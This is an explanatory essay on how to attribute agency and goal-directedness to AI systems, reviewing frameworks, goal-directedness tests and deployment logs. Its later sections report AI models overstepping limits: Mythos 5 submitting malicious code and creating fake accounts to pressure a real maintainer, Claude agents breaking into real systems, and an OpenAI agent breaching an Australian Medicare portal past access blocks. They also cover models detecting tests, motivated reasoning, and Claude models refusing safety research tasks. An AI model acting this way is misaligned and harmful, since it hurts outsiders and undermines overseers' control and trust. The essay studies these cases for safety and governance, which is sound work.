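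Even a full record of a system's behaviour leaves an observer a lot of freedom in choosing which goals and beliefs to attribute to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could determine a person's utility function because they assumed that her preferences were known. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and point out that the combinations of goal and belief that fit it can be "of very different character". They regard this as a strength of their framework, in which an observer chooses both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it.

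### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but having to make a choice doesn't make it arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but once we specify the frame, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a simple rule converts her speed in one frame into her speed in the other. We also have good reasons to choose the track as the frame when we want to know whether the train will stop in time.

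Agency, like speed, depends on facts that hold whatever we call them, such as whether a thermostat's rule changes when someone replaces the heater. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines an agent relative to choices that the modeller must specify: what counts as outside the system, which states count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains the system. The paper denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect", and compares systems only when those choices match. By that standard, we shouldn't rank a thermostat judged together with its designers over ten years against a robot judged alone over an afternoon.

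A rule for converting between frames is harder to find. Jørgensen and colleagues come closest by requiring that a coarse model and a detailed one predict the same results when someone intervenes. This rules out some frames as false, such as one that treats a country as a single agent when the country behaves like a lottery. They also exclude trivial agents, which removes other frames, but many pass both tests. The same group can count as one agent under one standard of rationality and not under another. Jørgensen and colleagues also think that any further limits on how to translate interventions from the detailed model to the coarse one must come from the context.

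Other researchers hope to define agency without relying on an observer's choices. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which responds to a paper by Abel and others, argues that any theory of agency must build on the thermodynamics of life and adaptive behaviour. This is promising for organisms, because a bacterium has to keep itself intact, which suggests a boundary and a goal that no observer had to supply. It is less clear how this would help with a language-model agent, which does not have to maintain the computer it runs on and may share that computer with many copies of itself.

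*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also objects that verdicts based on the intentional stance can vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It favors agent determinism, which tries to explain how an agent initiates its own actions. A successful explanation might identify the source of an action, but a safety researcher would still have to decide which of the system's effects to examine.

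### Can a safety purpose fix the frame?

The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* says that a language model can seem like a conversational partner to users, a statistical pattern-matcher to computer scientists and a strategic actor to market analysts. People describe the model in ways that suit their work. Safety work might be specific enough to settle all four choices that Abel and colleagues describe.

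Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to pick variables for things "we are concerned with", either because an agent could use them to exert influence or because they are valuable in themselves. Suppose a streaming company has a chatbot that talks to customers who want to cancel. Every weekend the company retrains it to favour the kinds of messages after which customers stayed. A regulator worries that the chatbot will learn to mislead customers.

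Her worry determines which variables she includes: what the chatbot writes, what customers come to believe about cancelling, and whether they cancel. It also leads her to draw the boundary around both the current chatbot and its retraining, because next month's messages will depend on both. No employee reads the messages before they go out, so she has no reason to trace each one back to a person. For adaptation, she cares whether the chatbot would stop sending misleading messages if they stopped working. She can test the supposed goal by checking whether it predicts next month's messages better than the script the company says the chatbot follows.

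Anyone with the same worry would probably choose a similar frame, and the company could repeat the regulator's experiments and get the same results. Fire inspectors similarly test curtains under conditions chosen to resemble a house fire. Whether a curtain counts as flammable depends on how hot the flame is and how long it burns, but that doesn't make flammability a matter of taste.

But this method requires the regulator to know in advance what harm to look for. If the chatbot started signing customers up to longer contracts, and her model had no variable for contracts, she would miss the change. Leaving out a variable can also lead an investigator to the wrong remedy. Suppose a coding agent keeps a server running because it needs the server to finish a job. If the investigator's model includes the server but not the job, the procedure will label the server as the agent's utility, just as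 it labelled the thermometer for the third modeller. The investigator may then expect the agent to protect the server indefinitely, even though the agent would stop once the job was cancelled.

Kenton and colleagues also require a clear way to measure and intervene on each variable. This conflicts with choosing variables for the harms that people care about, since a false belief or a loss of trust is hard to measure and harder to alter in an experiment. The regulator may have to count cancellations instead, which doesn't distinguish a customer who stays because she was misled from one who changed her mind. The regulator could also record customers' beliefs as a single yes-or-no answer or as a hundred separate opinions, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may affect whether their procedure finds an agent at all.

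The most practical objection is that the company also has a purpose, and can choose a frame to suit it. If the law placed extra duties on agents, the company would want a frame in which its chatbot is not one. It could draw the boundary around the chatbot as it runs from Monday to Friday, with its parameters frozen. It could attribute each renewal to the customer who clicked "keep my subscription". It could describe the chatbot's only goal as producing likely text, and count only changes to its parameters as adaptation. Each of these choices has some precedent in the research literature, and together they make the chatbot count as a device. If something went wrong, the same company might prefer a frame in which the chatbot is an agent, so that it could blame the chatbot. Timaite and Castelle warn about this practice, which they call "agency washing".

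The tests that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would not necessarily exclude the company's frame, because a model of a frozen chatbot can be perfectly accurate for a week. The regulator would have to object that the frame is wrong for her purpose, and her authority to insist on that comes from the law rather than from a theory of agency. She could protect herself by specifying the harm, the boundary and the period before anyone runs a test, rather than leaving those choices to the developer. She could also avoid the word "agent" by requiring the company to show that its retraining does not teach the chatbot to mislead customers. That would leave much less to argue about than a rule that agents need a licence, which the company could contest by arguing about the frame.

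## What do tests on language-model agents show?

The regulator would need a test she could run on a language model. Researchers have built a few since 2024, mostly in small artificial worlds where they can work out the best behaviour. Most measure how well a model pursues a goal someone has given it. Very few change the effects of the model's actions and then check whether its behaviour changes too.

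### Ability and effort

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. MEG can't separate the two. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues instead compared what a model achieves with what its measured abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

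Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over the policies available to a system with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks that Everitt and colleagues designed all involve blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest one, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. One reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2. To find out how well a model measures, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it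 only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers that a model with the same errors would build if it always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Take three blocks of 9, 8 and 6 centimetres, with made-up results. The possible towers are 17, 15 and 14 centimetres high, so a random choice averages 15.33. Suppose the simulation shows that a model that measured as well as it can would build the tallest tower 90% of the time and the second tallest otherwise, for an average of 16.8. In the real task the model measures each block once, and builds the three towers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, for an average of 16.1. Then

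$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{16.1 - 15.33}{16.8 - 15.33} \approx 0.52.$$

The model's towers averaged 95% of the greatest possible height, but it gained about half of what its abilities would have allowed. A model that was bad at measuring could build shorter towers and still score 1 by making full use of its abilities.

Three harder tasks required the models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one task, the models had to both plan and build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task included all of this and also required measuring.

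Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

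The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, their order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just about one task.

But a model that takes few measurements may still be goal-directed. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, so it might be balancing accuracy against length. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that people also balance their stated goals against others, such as saving energy. Their tests also had to leave out models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses. Such models have since become the norm, so the specific scores are now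 mainly of historical interest.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with some of their difficult cases, including the stone and the black hole. In both cases, though, acting at random is as good as anything else, so the formula divides zero by zero. That may be the right outcome, since a test cannot measure a system's effort if nothing the system does makes a difference.

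### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first published in February 2026, Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The map showed the whole grid, so the model didn't have to explore or remember. The researchers generated 300 grids, with 7 to 15 squares on a side and layouts ranging from open floors to mazes. They ran the model ten times on each and compared every move with the best available ones.

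On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in full mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult, and none made a statistically significant difference to performance. The model was therefore not relying on a fixed tendency, such as moving towards the lower right.

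A second set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in those runs were towards the key, although it made few mistakes overall. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67% of the time, whereas an agent that didn't care about keys would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

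They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The best kind of probe correctly identified about 70% of squares as wall, floor, goal or the model's own position. It usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

These decoded maps can help distinguish a system that misjudges where things are from one that isn't pursuing the goal. If the model makes a wrong move because it mislocates the goal, the move should be right on its decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four directions often lead towards a goal in open space. The figure therefore does not mean that mapping errors caused 58% of the model's mistakes.

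The probes could also predict the model's next move, with 42% accuracy before the model had written out any reasoning and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, they could predict all five of the next moves 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, and the model may have shifted from representing the whole grid to choosing a step.

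A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, such as the map itself. Replacing everything the network computes about the map is not very different from giving it another map, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chooses its moves using the internal map that the probes found. They call the causal link an open challenge.

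Xu and Rivera had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness from internal activity, using the classifier that separated versions of Llama 2 by how sparse their training feedback was. They trained it on models that had practised one set of mathematics problems and tested it on models that had practised another. It still correctly ranked the models that got feedback on one word fragment per text, on ten, and on all of them, so it had evidently learned something general about sparse feedback. Xu and Rivera treat this as a sign of goal-directedness because, they argue, an agent with rare rewards has to look further ahead. That is plausible for a program that has to cross a maze to get any reward, but a language model that gets feedback on one random word fragment does not have to plan for it.

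### How close is this to a causal test?

Moving the goal in a grid doesn't quite test for counterfactual adaptation. The map shows where the goal is, so a fixed rule such as "move towards the goal" would pass every rotation and reflection. A better test would tell the model that "up" now moves it down, and check whether it reversed its moves. A further test would tell it that reaching the goal no longer mattered, and check whether it stopped moving towards it.

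Two of the experiments are close to causal tests, though nobody designed them as such. Removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves, and the model went from always picking it up to doing so in 17% of runs. Some of those pickups may have been incidental, since the model collects a key automatically by stepping on its square. We would expect this drop from a system that fetches the key in order to open the door. But removing the door is only one kind of change, and the door's absence was visible on the map, so a rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would produce the same drop.

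The other is an experiment with prompts, in which Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The second prompt describes a world in which success is worth nothing, and the model did build lower towers in response. But it might have been responding to the discouraging tone rather than to the worthlessness of the result. One way to separate these explanations would be to tell the model in a neutral tone that nobody would use the tower.

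Researchers can also vary what is at stake for the model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Their scenarios varied whether the model faced replacement and how much autonomy it had, among other things. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused safety research tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but if a model never sabotages anything, comparing the scenarios cannot show whether the threat of replacement would affect its behaviour.

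### Telling a model that its target is real

In an experiment that followed a security incident, the behaviour almost always appeared. The incident happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended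 scope in nine of 43 runs.

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. A model on a long task periodically writes itself a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, removed the misleading language and added as many as 16 clarifications. They then let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A separate program with no internet access imitated the results of the model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

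The clarifications said, in various ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. One said that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, another that the account was outside the authorised targets, and a third that the attack would have consequences for real people. The researchers ran Mythos 5 25 times with each number of clarifications they tested. Its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

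The model's answers to questions did change. Given about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. For some of the models, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent for the others. Asking a model what it considers harmful is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

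In causal terms, the experimenters changed one described consequence of the attack, from an effect on a fictional character to an effect on a real person, and the policy did not change. This is evidence that Mythos 5's choice to attack in this situation did not depend on whether a real person would suffer. With 25 runs, the experimenters could have missed a small effect, since a true attack rate of 89% would still produce 25 attacks out of 25 about one time in twenty. But they can rule out a large effect, at least from this sort of notice.

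Mythos 5 could still be an agent despite this result, because an agent has to adapt to some changes in what its actions do, but not to all of them. For example, a mouse will take the same route to a piece of cheese whether or not the cheese belongs to another mouse. This shows that ownership is not part of what the mouse is pursuing. To test whether it is pursuing the cheese, we would move the cheese and see whether the mouse changes its route.

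For Mythos 5, the equivalent of moving the cheese would be to make the attack useless for finding the flag. One of the 16 clarifications stated that it was useless, because nothing in the simulated network used the maintainer's software. The model still attacked in all 25 runs with every clarification in place. This does not rule out that it was attacking to get the flag, because the researchers combined the clarifications at random and did not isolate this one. The edited summary was also inconsistent, since it still listed the attack among the planned next steps. The model may not have accepted the clarification, because when the researchers questioned it during these runs, it said more and more often that the attack would help with its task.

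Other evidence suggests that the model's behaviour did depend on what would work. During the original incident, the software site suspended the model's first two fake accounts, and the model then created a third with a different kind of email address. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on an attack after finding that it could neither send email nor create an account. A system that drops a plan because it won't work is responding to the consequences of its actions, though these were observations and not controlled changes.

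In another edit, the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and the model then attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Its policy was therefore not rigid, and the instruction changed it far more than a description of the harm had. This might reassure a developer who can anticipate and forbid every harm, but for harms that nobody has thought to forbid, the developer would be relying on the model to respond to the harm itself.

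### A test that the model has to believe

All of this assumes that the model acts as if the changed text were true, but the experimenter can control only the text.

Mythos 5 was hard to convince that the maintainer was real. When the researchers asked, it often answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited the year being 2026, even though that was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

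Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, even though it had learned little that would support this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, and in favour of one in a single run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". If they are right, it is a particular problem for causal tests, which assume that a system's view of the consequences shapes what it does. In these runs, the influence seems to have gone the other way.

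Disbelief can make a sensitive system look insensitive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would attack a simulated target 60% of the time and a real one 10% of the time. If it accepts the experimenter's notice that the target is real in only one run out of five, its attack rate after the notice will be

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 50\%.$$

A real difference of 50 percentage points has shrunk to 10, and with 25 runs of each kind a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

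A model may also recognise that the whole situation is a test. This can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, because it expects no harm to follow. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in their 100 scenarios, where they recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated:

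| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always said, correctly, that the results were fabricated. The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those models are better aligned or just better at spotting the test. If an experimenter told such a model that its target was real and the model held back, the experimenter would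 not know whether it did so because of the harm or because it suspected a test.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models broke into real systems. The testers had accidentally changed the consequences without telling the system, which by itself shows no more than swapping Mr Jones's turf overnight. But the models could have found out, because they had evidence that they were on the real internet, which Anthropic reports they tended to disregard or misread. OpenAI has also found that models doing real work inside the company sometimes reason that they are in a simulation, at a rate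 of 0.76%.

An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by changing consequences that the model can check. If she swaps the archive and delete commands in a sandbox, the model can test one on a spare file instead of relying on her description. The commands have their new effects whether or not the files matter to anyone. The same method could show whether a model was pursuing the flag, by closing off a route and letting the model discover that it was closed. The method would not work for harm to outsiders, which safety researchers most want to know about, because a model cannot check whether an attack would hurt a real person without carrying it out, and no responsible experimenter would put a real person at risk.

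## Can impact be measured in deployed systems?

Deployed agents affect real people, and many leave logs. Researchers can't read the directness or scale of an agent's impact straight from a log, so they look at quantities that should correlate with them: how many of the agent's actions a person approves, how long it works unattended, what it has permission to do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how many people or how much money those actions affect.

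### Catalogues of agents

*The AI Agent Index* uses directness as an entry requirement but does not measure it. Its compilers asked whether each system had meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, judged by Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. They listed 67 systems, nearly all in use or open source by the end of 2024. For each system, they filled in 33 fields, including the tools it can use, how to shut it down and what is known about how people use it. They used public information and asked the developers for corrections, and 36% of the developers replied.

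Developers had published documentation for 47 of the 67 systems, but a safety policy for only 13. Only five systems had public information about the developer's own safety tests, and six had public information about tests by outsiders. The index is therefore a better guide to the systems' capabilities than to what they have done. Its entry requirement also has little to do with how widely a system is used. The compilers left out many customer-service bots, which may talk to huge numbers of people, but included 18 academic projects.

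*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives more weight to scale, covering 30 products that are both highly agentic and widely used. It also has a category of information on autonomy and control. Because the criteria changed, the drop from 67 systems to 30 does not mean there are fewer agents.

### Approval and unattended work

Developers can see much more than the compilers of a catalogue can. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from software that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. It also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of this material, so they had Claude classify it.

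A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. The true figure is probably lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Unread approvals can make a system's impact look less direct than it is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an office worker approves 90% of an agent's actions but reads only a fifth of the requests. The log will show that 10% of the actions went ahead without approval. The share that took effect without anyone reading them is

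$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.82.$$

A company could estimate how carefully people read requests by planting a few bad ones and counting how many they reject. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

Approval figures can also exaggerate directness. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Some of them were evidently watching for trouble instead of checking every step. Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require a person to approve each action. The company sells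 agents and would benefit from such a rule. Its argument is sound for work that people can stop halfway and correct, but much weaker for a bank transfer, which may be complete before anyone notices it.

The length of unattended work is easier to measure. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn, although these turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A long turn gives an agent more time to act before a person looks, but a turn's length is a poor measure of how much the agent does. Anthropic offers a mode that produces text 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute job that ran 2.5 times as fast would take 18 minutes and make the same changes. An agent can also divide a job among several others that work at once, which shortens the turn without involving a person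 at an earlier point in the work.

### Permissions, reversibility and the size of the effects

A list of an agent's permissions shows some of what it could do without further help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. That access would have been a warning sign. But a list of permissions can overstate an agent's impact, because the agent may never use most of them, or understate it, if the agent can bypass access restrictions.

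Reversibility matters because people can often repair a mistake that they catch late. Claude judged that only 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That sounds reassuring, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and agents take many actions per job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a job of 200 actions would include at least one with probability

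$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 0.80.$$

These actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most jobs may include none while a few include many. A figure per job would be more useful than one per action, but Anthropic could not calculate it for its customers' agents because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. Judging actions one at a time can also hide a loss. For example, reading a confidential file changes nothing on the computer, but nobody can undo the disclosure. Someone can restore a deleted file from a backup.

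Counting the people or money affected comes closest to measuring scale, but the available figures mostly count users. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, who are not necessarily the people affected. A programmer who spends ten minutes with an agent changing a hospital's pharmacy software could affect far more people than one who spends a week with it on a private hobby project.

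In the earlier study, Claude also scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning how much harm could follow if something went wrong, and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent operated independently of instructions. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Installing disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
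| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The two scores measure different things, since the system check scored as high on independence as the theft of keys but far lower on risk. Anthropic says the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, because Claude had no fixed criteria for each level. The company also could not tell whether an action had any effect outside a test. It does not know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades, and it believes many of the apparent thefts were security exercises. The group with the highest risk score in the table may therefore have done little or no harm.

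### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for Australia's public health care system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read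 it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there were no "broader compromises" but called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

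This is a fairly detailed record of impact, covering what the agent reached, what it read and wrote, what it apparently left alone, and how long the people responsible took to find out. It also shows that a single measure can be badly misleading. The agent had no permissions on the server, so an inspector who checked only permissions would have expected it to have no effect there. A count of harmed patients would also be zero, as far as anyone knows, even though an outsider's program had been able to run commands on a government computer.

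The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The hazard category helps with cases like the Medicare break-in. People could disagree about which term fits the break-in, but a register that included only proven harm might leave it out.

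The record is much less informative about the agent's goal. The agent moved to a second site after failing at the first and, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register, reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. This looks like persistence in the search for spending data, but training might have given the agent a habit of breaking through any barrier, whatever lay behind it. The agent might also have taken the portal for part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 did with the software maintainer. Writing a test file is a common way to check how much control one has over a server, and the agent could have wanted that control to reach the data or for its own sake.

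Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities with a replay, using a copy of the portal that shows all the spending figures on its front page. An agent that only wanted the figures would have no reason to break in, while one that habitually breaks through barriers might still do so.

Investigators would learn more from the agent's own records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs (including the agent's chain of thought), system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and make them available after an incident. Public databases usually lack these records because reporting is voluntary and the contents may be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues would use them to look for three kinds of cause, each with its own remedy: problems in the system, such as the missing safeguards in the Medicare case; problems in its surroundings, such as the flaw in the portal;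 and errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding what its task allowed. Only the third depends on how the agent interpreted its task, and the published timeline contains no reasoning that would confirm such an error. Even a full chain of thought might not settle the matter, since Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide such behaviour.

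### Rules based on degrees of agency

Several researchers have proposed setting rules according to how much agency a system has. In 2023, a group at OpenAI led by Yonadav Shavit described "agenticness" as a matter of degree that depends on how complex a system's goals and environment are, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can act with little supervision. They offered a framework for discussion, without a way to calculate a score. Their description also combined ability with independence, so a system could become more agentic if its developers made it more capable or if they stopped checking its work.

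Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, object that most tests developers now use conflate intelligence with agency, because they measure how many tasks an agent completes. A regulator who wants to limit agency without banning intelligent systems would need to measure the two separately.

They would measure three properties instead:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision from one task to another.
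- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a human.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its strategy.

They propose to read these from a language model's internal activity with probes, the small classifiers that Arghal and colleagues used to decode a model's map of its maze. For each property, researchers would train one probe to read its level and another to find a direction in the model's internal activity that raises or lowers it. A regulator or developer would then choose a target between −1 and 1, and the software would adjust the model as it ran:

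$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activity in one network layer, $v$ is the direction for the chosen property, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. The software would adjust $\alpha$ until the first probe's reading matched the target. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders" and adapt them from a 2024 system by Yida Chen and others, which used probes to read and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

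Regulators could use impact measurements in pre-release tests similar to car crash tests, and to set limits for particular industries and absolute ceilings for the most dangerous cases. Insurers could use them to set premiums.

Nobody has shown that this works for agency. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say that the approach needs validation on different kinds of agent. The success with users' attributes is encouraging, but a model can represent a user's age at one moment, whereas persistence appears only over many steps. Steering with the same kind of instrument that does the measuring is also risky. The software could push the persistence reading down to its target while the agent kept working around every obstacle, and only tests of behaviour would reveal this.

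The three properties also depend partly on intelligence. An agent that cannot think of a second strategy will score low for persistence, however single-minded it is, and making reasonable assumptions takes ability too. The readings would not measure impact either. None of the three properties concerns scale. Independent operation comes closest to directness, but it describes the model's tendency to ask for help, and the probe's reading would stay the same if a developer gave the model a bank account.

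Combining the readings into one level of agency would create another problem, because a limit on the total could allow a dangerous combination of properties and forbid a harmless one. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. Yet persistence despite access blocks seems to have been the problem at the Medicare portal.

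Governments have so far done little to regulate agents as a separate category. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework specifically for agents, which Singapore published in January 2026. According to the framework, there is no consensus on what defines an agent, so it lists common features, such as planning and acting somewhat independently over several steps towards a user's goal. These features identify which systems the framework covers but don't rank them by how much damage they could do.

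### What a regulator needs before release

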